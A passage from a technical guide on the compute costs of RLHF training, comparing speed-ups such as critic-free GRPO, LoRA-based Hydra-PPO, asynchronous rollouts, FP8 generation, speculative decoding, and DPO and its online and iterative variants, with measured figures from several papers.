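| Recomputing the policy's log-probabilities | 2N | 2N |
| Reference model's log-probabilities | 2N | 2N |
| Reward network's score | 2N | 2N |
| Critic's prediction | 2N | – |
| Policy update | 6N | 6N |
| Critic update | 6N | – |
| Total outside generation | 20N | 12N |
| Generation | 2N | 2N |

For an 8-billion-parameter model and a 1,000-token answer, 20N FLOP per token comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which takes an H100 about 0.4 seconds at 40% utilisation. Generating the answer takes only a tenth as much arithmetic.

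### Why generation is slow

For every new token, the GPU has to read the model's weights, which take up 16 GB in an 8-billion-parameter model. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so each token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed. Generating one 1,000-token answer on its own therefore takes about 4.8 seconds, twelve times as long as all the scoring and updating that follows.

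Generating many answers together lets one read of the weights produce a token for each of them. By the figures above, arithmetic would become the limit at about 300 simultaneous answers, but memory limits the number sooner, because every answer needs its own key-value cache. An H100 that holds one copy of the policy has 64 GB left, enough for about 120 answers of 1,000 tokens by Besta and colleagues' formula, or only seven of 16,384 tokens. The GPU also has to read those caches for each new token. In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured GPU utilisation below 40% during generation on three kinds of GPU. Scoring doesn't have this problem, because the answer already exists and the model can process all its tokens at once.

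Answers also differ in length, and in ordinary synchronous training the update can't start until the last one is complete. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that in one batch from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half the answers finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took about 123. The GPUs were therefore working on the last 1% of the answers for about three-quarters of the generation phase.

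### How much of the time generation takes

In Hu and colleagues' profile of Llama 2 7B on A100s, the predecessor to the H100, generation took 80% of PPO training time. Their own framework cut that share to 56%, so the 80% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The share varies a lot in more recent runs, as Cheng and colleagues' measurements of their Cantonese models show. Their 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

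| Source | Set-up | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 7B, early profile | 80% |
| Hu and colleagues | 7B, older framework (DeepSpeed-Chat) | 69% |
| Hu and colleagues | 7B, OpenRLHF | 56% |
| Iso and colleagues | 8B, two maths runs | 66% and 72% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7B | 64% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 8B and 30B, limit of 4,096 tokens | 37% and 23% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 8B and 30B, limit of 16,384 tokens | 81% and 87% |

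Answer length accounts for much of the difference between Cheng and colleagues' two runs. When they raised the length limit and moved from school arithmetic to a harder mix of tasks, generation time in the 8-billion-parameter run rose from about 24 to 373 seconds per step, while the rest of the step rose from 41 to 89 seconds. The later run had 1.5 times as many rollouts per step, but also twice as many GPUs. The 30-billion-parameter model's answers averaged only about 3,700 tokens, so a few answers that ran to the limit took up most of the time.

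The share of time spent on generation also depends on the type of task. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a share of 66–73% on maths but 56% on an office-assistant task, even though the 56% includes the time that tools take to run. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites shares of roughly 70%, 85% and, for very long answers, over 90%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that the generation phase typically takes 15–20 minutes for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

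Most of these newer figures come from reasoning models, which write far more than a chat assistant does. The runs by Iso and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues also used GRPO and automatic checks, so they spent no time on a critic or reward network. For PPO on ordinary chat answers, 56% is probably a better first guess than 80%.

The share sets a ceiling on every saving. If a stage takes a fraction R of the time and a change makes it α times as fast, the whole step speeds up by

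$$S = \frac{1}{R/\alpha + (1-R)}$$

When generation takes 70% of the step time (R = 70%), doubling its speed makes the step 1.54 times as fast, while eliminating all the other work would make it only 1.43 times as fast.

### Removing the critic

Critic-free algorithms replace the critic's prediction with a baseline taken from other answers. GRPO generates G answers to the same prompt and gives answer i the advantage

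$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Leave-one-out REINFORCE, based on an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each answer with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO gives them advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the leave-one-out method gives 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. Both methods make the best answer more probable and the worst one less probable. A third algorithm, ReMax, uses the reward of the policy's most probable answer as the baseline, so it must also generate that answer.

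Dropping the critic removes 8N of the 20N of compute outside generation, a cut of 40%. If time falls in proportion and the number of rollouts stays the same, the whole step gets only 12% shorter when generation takes 70% of the time, and 8% shorter when it takes 80%.

Removing the critic can also save GPUs instead of time. In Hu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter set-up, the critic used four of the 16 GPUs and trained at the same time as the policy, so removing it would free a quarter of the GPUs but might barely shorten the step. For an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the critic also frees 128 GB of memory. A team can use that memory to generate more answers at once, which may save more time than skipping the critic's computation does.

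GRPO's main weakness is that answers with nearly identical rewards give the policy almost no training signal, as with Xie and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter probe. A critic can supply a useful baseline even when a prompt has only one answer. It also predicts at every token, while GRPO applies one score to the whole answer. Besta and colleagues describe PPO's updates as less noisy for this reason, and some reasoning systems have gone back to using a critic.

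### Sharing one base model

LoRA reduces the memory needed for training. For each frozen weight matrix W, it adds two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have an inner dimension of 64, they contain about 3% as many parameters as W. Only the thin matrices need gradients and the extra numbers that Adam stores.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, went further with a method called Hydra-PPO, in which all four PPO models share one set of base weights. It works like this:

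1. One language model gets two output layers, one that predicts the next token and one that gives a score. It learns both jobs together from preference pairs, with the reward loss weighted at 0.1.
2. The online stage adds two sets of LoRA matrices to that model. With one set switched on, it is the policy. With the other, it is the critic.
3. With both sets switched off, the same model serves as the reference model and the reward network.

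A shared base with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB of memory. Two sets of LoRA matrices, each with 2% as many parameters as the base, add about 5 GB. The total is about 21 GB instead of 288 GB, not counting activations and caches.

The researchers measured memory and time per A100 with Llama 7B on questions from StackExchange. They estimated the figures for full PPO, which required too many resources for them to run. The joined variant uses one set of LoRA matrices for both policy and critic.

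| Method | Batch size | Models | Activations | Total memory | Generation and scoring, per answer | Update, per answer | Total time, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB | – | – | – |
| PPO with LoRA | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB | 17.23 s | 1.52 s | 18.75 s |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB | 4.88 s | 1.59 s | 6.47 s |
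| Joined Hydra-PPO | 4 | 14.3 GB | 51.4 GB | 67.9 GB | 4.63 s | 0.38 s | 5.01 s |

Total memory is about the same for the three LoRA methods because Santacroce and colleagues used the memory they saved for larger batches. The larger batches also explain the 65% cut in time. Generating four answers at once takes little longer than generating one, so generation time per answer fell by a factor of 3.5, while Hydra-PPO's updates didn't get any faster. Current software for generating answers already handles many at once, so the time saving would probably be smaller today, but the memory saving should be less affected.

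The effect on quality depended on model size. The next table gives each method's average win rate against the others, as judged by GPT-4. The averages cover four datasets for the larger model and two for the smaller one.

| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| PPO with LoRA | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Hydra-PPO | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 46.5% | 47.5% |

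At 7 billion parameters, Hydra-PPO did best, possibly because the combined training produced a better reward network. At 1.3 billion, it did worse than PPO with separate models. The combined model was already behind ordinary SFT before the online stage, at 43.5% to 49.1%, and Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a model this small lacks the capacity for both tasks. The joined variant was the fastest but ended up below SFT at both sizes. On StackExchange, its policy learned to repeat its answers.

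The comparison didn't include full PPO, so it doesn't show what LoRA loses compared with training all the weights. LoRA runs can also have problems in newer systems. Cheng and colleagues needed several attempts at their 30-billion-parameter LoRA run, partly because the generation and training software computed different token probabilities.

### Giving generation its own software and GPUs

Older frameworks kept all four models on the same GPUs, which left little memory for generating many answers at once. OpenRLHF spreads the models over different GPUs and generates answers with vLLM, a program built for fast text generation. vLLM packs key-value caches tightly into memory and starts a new answer as soon as another finishes.

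Hu and colleagues compared this with a tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat. For 1,024 prompts with 7-billion-parameter models on 16 GPUs, generation time fell from 590 to 263 seconds and total time from 855 to 471 seconds. Across four model sizes up to 70 billion parameters, training was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast.

However, updates at 7 billion parameters slowed from 126 to 171 seconds because they ran on fewer GPUs. The software also has to copy the new weights to the generation engine after every update, which took 4 seconds at 7 billion parameters and 112 seconds at 70 billion. Both delays are small compared with the time saved. But a dedicated engine is now normal, and Iso and colleagues already use vLLM in their baseline, so a team with up-to-date software can't expect to double its speed by adding one.

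Separating the stages also lets teams mix different kinds of GPU. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scheduler that assigns each part of the work to suitable hardware, and it averaged 3.17 times the throughput of existing systems. Those systems are designed for identical GPUs on a fast network, so the gain applies to teams that have to use a mixture.

### Overlapping the stages

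Even with a good engine, GPUs wait for each other. OPPO, a system by Yan and colleagues, reduces this waiting partly by having the reward network process each answer in chunks while the policy is still generating it. This doesn't change the answers or the update. Chunks of about 500 tokens worked best, because very small ones make the GPUs switch between jobs too often.

OPPO also starts more answers than it needs. With a batch of 112 and eight extra prompts, it starts 120 answers, updates the policy on the first 112 to finish and carries the other eight into the next step. The slowest answers therefore don't delay the batch, and the work on them isn't lost.

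With a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary training took 4,200 minutes to reach a given reward. Early scoring alone reduced this to 3,500 minutes, carrying answers over alone reduced it to 2,700, and using both reduced it to 2,300. About 78% of answers went into the update without delay and 20% waited one step. Final accuracy on five benchmarks was about the same as with ordinary training.

OPPO's headline speed-up of 1.8 to 2.8 times is relative to TRL, a popular but basic library. The gain was much smaller against stronger systems. A step took 100 seconds with OPPO, 125 with one version of VeRL and 110 with AReaL, so OPPO was 1.26 and 1.10 times as fast, respectively. These smaller speed-ups are better for planning unless a team is using TRL.

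### Training on answers from an older policy

Asynchronous training goes further by letting generation continue while the policy is updating. The GPUs rarely wait, but some answers come from weights that are several updates old. He et al. note that it also requires two copies of the policy, one for generating and one for training.

Iso and colleagues measured a synchronous step at 185 seconds on 32 GPUs and an asynchronous one, with answers at most one update old, at 75 seconds on 64 GPUs. If both steps processed the same batch, the asynchronous step took 60% less elapsed time but only 19% less GPU time.

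Old answers are a problem because the current policy would have written them with different probabilities. Training can correct for this by weighting each answer by an importance ratio, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a whole answer, the ratio is a product over all its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable, the ratio is about 21,000, and that one answer far outweighs the rest of the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies such large ratios as a source of unstable updates. Capping them makes training more stable but biases it, and if each answer's ratio is capped separately, using larger groups of answers doesn't remove the bias.

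How much lag training can tolerate depends on the method. Yan and colleagues found that a lag of five updates slowed learning and lowered the final reward. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost a lot of accuracy at a lag of 16 and collapsed at 32. A correction to the gradients recovered most of the lost accuracy at 16 and kept training stable at 32. A lag of one is a much safer starting point, and it caused no visible trouble in Iso and colleagues' run.

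*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates that happen while an answer is being written from those that happen while the finished answer waits in a queue. Shortening the queue reduces only the second kind. If three updates happen while an answer is being written, it will be at least three updates old however short the queue is.

Iso and colleagues describe learning speed as throughput multiplied by effectiveness, which is how much the policy learns from each unit of work. If asynchronous steps run 1.5 times as fast but the policy learns 20% less from each, it learns only 1.2 times as fast overall. The time needed to reach a given score is therefore a better measure than steps per hour.

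### Generating with fewer bits

Reading the weights is the slow part of generation, and storing them in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the amount to read. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 8-bit weights for generation and kept training in 16-bit precision. Generation was 10–20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30–50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. If generation takes 75% of the time, the whole step gets 7–13% shorter for the smaller model and 17–25% shorter for the larger one.

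The 8-bit copy is a slightly different policy from the one in training, so this method also needs importance ratios. Qiu and colleagues compute one for each token and cap it at 2:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{8-bit}}(\text{token})},\; 2\right)$$

A token with a probability of 0.30 under the training policy and 0.20 under the 8-bit copy gets a weight of 1.5. If its probability under the copy were 0.10, the ratio would be 3, which the cap would reduce to 2. Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems stayed close to that of the 16-bit run with this correction and was noticeably lower without it. In the mixture-of-experts model, the layer that chooses which parameters to use should stay in 16-bit precision, since small errors there send tokens to different parts of the network.

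Training in 8 bits as well brings the two policies closer together, but *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) finds that other sources of instability remain. Cheng and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model this way, with a correction. The run stayed stable even though the largest disagreement between the generation and training software reached 6.6 × 10¹³. They report a saving of 15–25% of step time, but that figure comes from the framework's documentation, not their own comparison.

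### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the probability distribution of the policy's answers. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass, keeping those that pass a test designed to preserve its own probabilities. Checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the GPU reads the policy's weights only once.

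In Iso and colleagues' two maths runs, a draft model that guessed three tokens made generation 1.5 and 1.8 times as fast, and the whole step 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast. Accuracy followed almost the same curve as without the draft model. Since this method needs no correction, it looks like a safer first choice than 8-bit generation for a model of this size.

Speculative decoding can slow generation if it is set up badly. Guessing from repeated phrases in the text, with no draft model, cut generation to 0.7 and 0.5 times its normal speed. In the run with a reasoning model, guessing seven tokens instead of three also made generation slower than normal. The speed-up also depends on the draft model's training data. In the same run, a draft model trained on general chat gave a speed-up of 1.19 times, compared with 1.53 times for one trained on the maths prompts.

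*Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* keeps training the draft model during the run so that it continues to match the policy. Full training steps ran 1.13 to 2.02 times as fast on maths and 1.26 to 1.41 times as fast on the office task, although the extra training made updates 6–20% longer. Iso and colleagues found that this helps when the draft model is poorly matched to the policy but adds almost nothing when the match is already good.

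### Using fewer rollouts

A team can also generate the same answers but train on only some of them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, noticed that their reward network was more reliable when its scores were very high or very low than when they were moderate. They generated several answers to each coding prompt, ranked them by score and tried different rules for choosing which to keep. The figures are the percentage of problems the trained policy solved at the first attempt.

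| Answers used for training | HumanEval | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 74.2 | 15.2 |
| One per prompt, unfiltered | 78.1 | 25.2 |
| Several per prompt, all kept | 80.2 | 29.8 |
| Only the best | 75.8 | 16.8 |
| The best and the worst | 82.4 | 30.4 |
| The best and a random other | 82.9 | 33.0 |

Keeping only the best answers removed nearly all the benefit of training. The policy apparently needs bad examples to move away from as well as good ones to copy. A test that takes little compute would have predicted the failure before training. When Zhang and colleagues kept the best and worst of the SFT model's answers, the reward network's scores explained 95% of the variation in actual correctness, compared with only 45% when they kept just the best.

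Filtering saves little time because the policy still has to write the discarded answers and the reward network still has to score them. Only the other 18N can be skipped. Discarding half the answers would save 9% of the time when generation takes 80% of it, and 14% when generation takes 70%. The better reason to filter is that it improves the policy.

Choosing prompts before the run reduces generation during it, but testing the prompts also takes rollouts. Cheng and colleagues tried every prompt four or eight times and found that their model never solved 28.0% of them and always solved 18.4%. Dropping both groups cut the number of rollouts needed in training by 46.4%. The 30-billion-parameter run used 57,600 rollouts, and without the filter it would have needed about 107,000 to get as many useful ones. But the test took about 97,000, almost twice as many as it saved in that run. Testing makes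 more sense for a long run or for prompts that a team will use again.

Testing prompts during the run avoids that upfront work. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards prompts whose answers all get the same reward and generates answers to more prompts until the batch is full. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) instead generates a few pilot answers to each prompt before deciding whether to generate the rest. With a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, its steps took about a third less time than DAPO's.

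The simplest change is to lower the length limit, which cuts off the slowest answers. In Cheng and colleagues' coding tests, 40% of rollouts reached the 16,384-token limit without producing a program, so a higher limit would only have wasted more time. Halving the limit would have been risky, because about 22% of the rollouts finished between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and some of those were presumably correct.

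### Where to start

The right saving depends on which stage is slowest, so it makes sense to measure before changing anything:

1. Run about 20 steps with realistic prompts and length limits. Record the time for generation, scoring, updates and copying weights, and note when 99% of the answers were finished and when the last one was.
2. If generation is the largest part, check that it runs on a dedicated engine with enough free memory for many answers. If the last few answers take most of the time, try carrying them over to the next step or lowering the limit. If all answers are slow, try speculative decoding, then 8-bit weights.
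3. If scoring and updates are the largest part, remove the critic or use a smaller one, and consider a smaller reward network.
4. If the models don't fit in memory, remove the critic, move Adam's averages off the GPU or use LoRA.
5. Leave asynchronous training until last, and start with a lag of one update. It can save a lot of time, but it is also the change most likely to harm the policy.

The best stage to speed up first differed between Cheng and colleagues' runs. In the long 8-billion-parameter run, a step took 462 seconds. Doubling the speed of generation would have cut that to 276 seconds, and doubling the speed of everything else would have cut it only to 418. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, generation accounted for about $950 of the run's $1,180. In the short 30-billion-parameter run, generation took only 23% of the time, so doubling its speed would have saved 12%. Doubling the speed of updates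 and log-probability calculations would have saved 34%.

One early profile isn't enough for a long run, because generation time can change during training. In one of Iso and colleagues' runs, it rose sharply over the first 100 steps as the policy learned to write longer answers. The benefit of each speedup also depends on which others are already in use. Speculative decoding made their synchronous steps 1.35 times as fast, but it made steps only 1.24 times as fast when asynchronous training already hid most of the generation time.

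## Training without a reward network: direct preference optimisation and distillation

Even a well-tuned online stage requires generating answers, scoring them and training on them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips this stage and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, much as the classic pipeline trains its reward network. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with a short derivation.

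### How the reward network drops out

PPO's objective adds up the reward and subtracts β times the drift from the reference model. For any given reward r, the policy that maximises this has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward over β. If β is 0.5 and one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, so nobody can build the policy directly from this formula.

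Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward network's loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

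There is no separate reward left in the loss. An answer's score is now β times the change in its log-probability since training began.

For the pair about the South African president, with β at 0.1, both scores start at zero because the policy and the reference model are identical. The labeller's choice therefore gets a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the Ramaphosa answer from −50 to −46 and lowers that of the Zuma answer from −8 to −10, the scores become 0.4 and −0.2, the labeller's choice gets a probability of 0.65, and the loss falls to 0.44. The Zuma answer is still far more probable, mostly because it is so short, but the DPO loss depends only on how much each answer's log-probability has changed.

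Each update raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the other's, giving more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

Direct preference optimisation still needs labels to identify the preferred answer, y_w, in each pair. A wrong label pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and there is no reward network in between to average out the error.

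### What DPO costs

Direct preference optimisation takes 8N FLOP per token, of which 6N is for the policy's forward and backward passes and 2N is for the frozen reference model. PPO takes 20N per rollout token.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO needs 144 GB for the weights and Adam's optimiser state, half of PPO's 288 GB. The preference pairs and the reference model don't change during training, so a team can run the reference model over the pairs once, store two log-probabilities per pair and unload it. Later passes need only 6N FLOPs per token and 128 GB.

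With a 7-billion-parameter policy and 1,000-token answers, one pass of direct preference optimisation over 92,000 pairs takes about 7 H100 hours, or $20 at $2.74 an hour. Training a reward network on the same pairs for two or three passes would cost $30–$45, and the online stage would add about $430.

The share of the total cost that DPO saves depends on who labelled the pairs. With labels from a mid-sized open model, DPO cuts the total from about $520 to about $70. With crowdworkers at $0.30 a pair, the labels alone cost $27,600, so DPO saves less than 2%.

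Several later methods, including ORPO and SimPO, also drop the reference model, which in theory reduces the compute to 6N. The saving can be hard to detect in practice. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO, ORPO and SimPO each took 2.0 A100-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 10,000 pairs.

### Measured against PPO

The measured difference in compute between PPO and DPO can be much smaller than the many-fold difference the arithmetic suggests. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7–8 billion parameters on eight A100s until the models reached a 65% win rate on single-turn dialogue. DPO took 48 GPU-hours, 28% fewer than the 67 PPO took including rollouts. Abas and colleagues don't state whether the 67 hours include training the reward network.

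Short answers probably explain part of this. Their dialogue answers averaged 75 tokens, so generation was unlikely to take up most of the compute. The gap was about thirtyfold for the smaller model in Cheng and colleagues' Cantonese project, which involved long chains of reasoning.

Comparing at an equal win rate is the right design, since a run that uses less compute but never reaches that win rate isn't a saving. But these numbers are hard to reconcile. Abas and colleagues also report that DPO needed 3.6 billion preference tokens to reach 65%. At 8N FLOP per token, that is 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model, nearly four times what 48 A100-hours could deliver at peak speed. Either the token count or the GPU-hours must measure something else, so the comparison shows little more than that DPO used somewhat less compute.

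PPO also crashed or needed a manual restart in two of ten runs. If each failure wasted half a run, PPO's average would rise from 67 to about 74 GPU-hours.

### Whether the policy is as good

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO was at least as good as PPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, but two studies from 2024 contradicted this finding.

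*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) gives a small example of how DPO can fail. A prompt has three possible answers. The labeller prefers the first to the second, and the reference model never gives the third. DPO can minimise its loss with a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time. The loss compares only the two labelled answers, so it reaches its minimum once the second has zero probability, and nothing in the data discourages the third. PPO can't produce this policy, because its KL penalty applies to the answers the policy generates and is infinite for any answer with zero probability under the reference model.

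The example is extreme, because a real reference model gives every answer at least a tiny probability. But DPO still has no control over answers that aren't in its preference pairs, and that includes most answers.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the more useful comparison for choosing a method. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model with both DPO and PPO on the same five datasets, each cut to at most about 61,000 examples. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the SFT model scored 56.8.

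| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, but the choice of dataset mattered more. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets by at least 2.3 points, so a team with a limited budget would do better to look for good preference pairs before adding an online stage.

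The average also hides differences between skills. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, and it was better on all five datasets. It scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but nearly all of that gain came from Chatbot Arena, where DPO had damaged the model badly. Safety scores on the other four datasets were almost the same. PPO scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness, mostly because of the Nectar dataset.

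A bigger reward network widened PPO's lead only slightly. Increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the UltraFeedback average from 62.2 to 62.8, though the score on school maths problems rose from 53 to 58.

Abas and colleagues' newer results also favour PPO. When people judged the answers, PPO beat DPO by 3.2 points on both dialogue (67.9% to 64.7%) and summarisation (63.7% to 60.5%). With 200 items per task, neither gap is distinguishable from chance, but PPO was ahead on all six of their tasks.

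PPO doesn't always outperform DPO, however. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a PPO policy trained on AI scores won 66% of comparisons on summarisation, with results that varied a lot between runs, while ordinary DPO won 67%. On helpful dialogue, PPO won 73% and DPO won 81%. PPO also has many settings to get wrong, which is a further disadvantage.

### Fresh answers for DPO

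PPO's advantage may come less from its algorithm than from its data, because it always trains on answers that the current policy has just written. DPO can also train on fresh answers. In online DPO, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, a labeller picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the new pair.

He, Zhao and colleagues compared this with DPO on a fixed dataset, using GPT-4-Turbo to judge the trained policies against reference answers:

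| Task | Fixed pairs | Fresh pairs, AI labels | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 67.2% | 78.5% | 160 → 207 |
| Helpfulness | 81.3% | 89.8% | 275 → 654 |
| Harmlessness | 77.9% | 83.6% | 115 → 45 |

The gains are large, but the answers also changed greatly in length. The helpful answers became more than twice as long, and AI judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The harmless answers shrank to 45 characters, about the length of a curt refusal. The fixed pairs presumably also came with the datasets' human labels, in which case the labels changed along with the answers. Fresh answers probably help, since several direct methods improved with them, but we can't tell from the table by how much.

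He, Zhao and colleagues' own method trains on fresh answers without pairing them. A language model scores several answers to each prompt, and the policy is then trained with a form of SFT that gives better answers exponentially more weight. The method needs no critic. It won 92.7% of comparisons on helpfulness with answers of only 362 characters, so online training doesn't inevitably make answers longer.

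### What fresh answers cost

Every fresh pair has to be generated and labelled, which brings back much of the cost that DPO removed. Yao and colleagues' method, DMAPO, shows how far this can go. It works like this:

1. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model writes four answers to each of 13,559 prompts, or 54,236 in total.
2. Three copies of Qwen3-8B score every answer, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth looks for flaws and can take off a small penalty.
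3. The method keeps an answer as a good example if all three scores are at least 7 out of 10, or as a bad one if all three are at most 4. The scores must also be close to each other.
4. The policy trains on the 1,871 answers that survive, using KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer.

Here are the times in A100-hours and the scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4o graded the answers out of 10, and the original model scored 7.41.

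| Method | Generation | Scoring | Training | Total | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on 10,000 existing pairs | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.08 |
| REINFORCE++ (online, no critic) | – | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 7.35 |
| DMAPO | 6.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 7.50 |

DMAPO uses the most compute of the three methods, even though it has the shortest training time. It uses 96% of that compute before training starts, and each example it keeps takes about 25 seconds of A100 time to find.

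The table understates the resources DPO needs because it leaves out the work of producing the 10,000 pairs, which somebody else had already done. It also lists no generation time for REINFORCE++, which generates answers during training. That time is presumably included in its 4.0 training hours.

Yao and colleagues also ran DPO on 742 pairs drawn from the filtered answers. It scored 7.35, compared with 7.08 from 10,000 existing pairs, which is a good sign for fresh, carefully filtered data. The 7.50 from keeping 3.45% of the answers is less convincing, because keeping 5% gave 7.25 and keeping 1% gave 7.18. A peak that narrow may partly reflect luck or tuning on the benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B, DMAPO scored slightly below the original model (7.80 against 7.85).

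Even at H100 prices, 13.8 GPU-hours cost less than $40. A team can also reuse the filtered set to try other settings on the same model, which spreads the cost over several training runs, but a different model would need its own set.

### Repeating the cycle

Fresh answers go stale as the policy changes, so iterative methods repeat the cycle in rounds. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, compared three of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 20,000 prompts per round:

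- XPO takes answers from the current policy and the reference model, and adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages exploration.
- INPO generates eight answers per prompt from the current policy and picks pairs through a small tournament.
- DENPO, their own method, trains a second copy of the policy as an "explorer", to produce answers that earlier pairs have covered poorly.

Exploration matters because a labeller can only reward answers that have been written. If the policy almost never produces the best kind of answer, that kind won't appear in the pairs the labeller compares. Nan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β.

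The methods were compared after equal numbers of rounds and also at nearly equal GPU-hours. The GPU-hour comparison is rare in this literature and much more useful for budgeting. The scores are win rates judged by AI models.

| Method | Rounds | H100 hours | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 3 | 37.7 | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| DENPO | 2 | 31.3 | 57.4% | 52.2% |
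| INPO | 6 | 45.9 | 45.6% | 33.8% |
| DENPO | 3 | 47.9 | 57.9% | 54.0% |

The last two rows exaggerate DENPO's advantage over INPO because the INPO run went on too long. After three rounds and about 22 GPU-hours, INPO averaged 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 50.8% on Arena-Hard. Another three rounds doubled the GPU-hours and left the model worse than the original on Arena-Hard. Stopping INPO after three rounds gets most of DENPO's gain in less than half the GPU-hours.

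DENPO's remaining lead is about four points on each benchmark, and it takes an extra 26 GPU-hours, or $71. Many teams would pay that. However, the equal-cost comparison uses only one run of each method, while the three-round averages come from three runs. With any method, teams should evaluate the policy after every round and keep the earlier checkpoints.

All of these methods still rely on a reward network to some extent. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork network supplied all the preferences. The team didn't have to train it or load a critic, but the network produced 16 to 20 judgements for every prompt in every round. This kind of iterative preference training has most of the parts of the online stage but runs them one after another in large batches, which is easier to organise.

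### Whether the labeller is really a teacher

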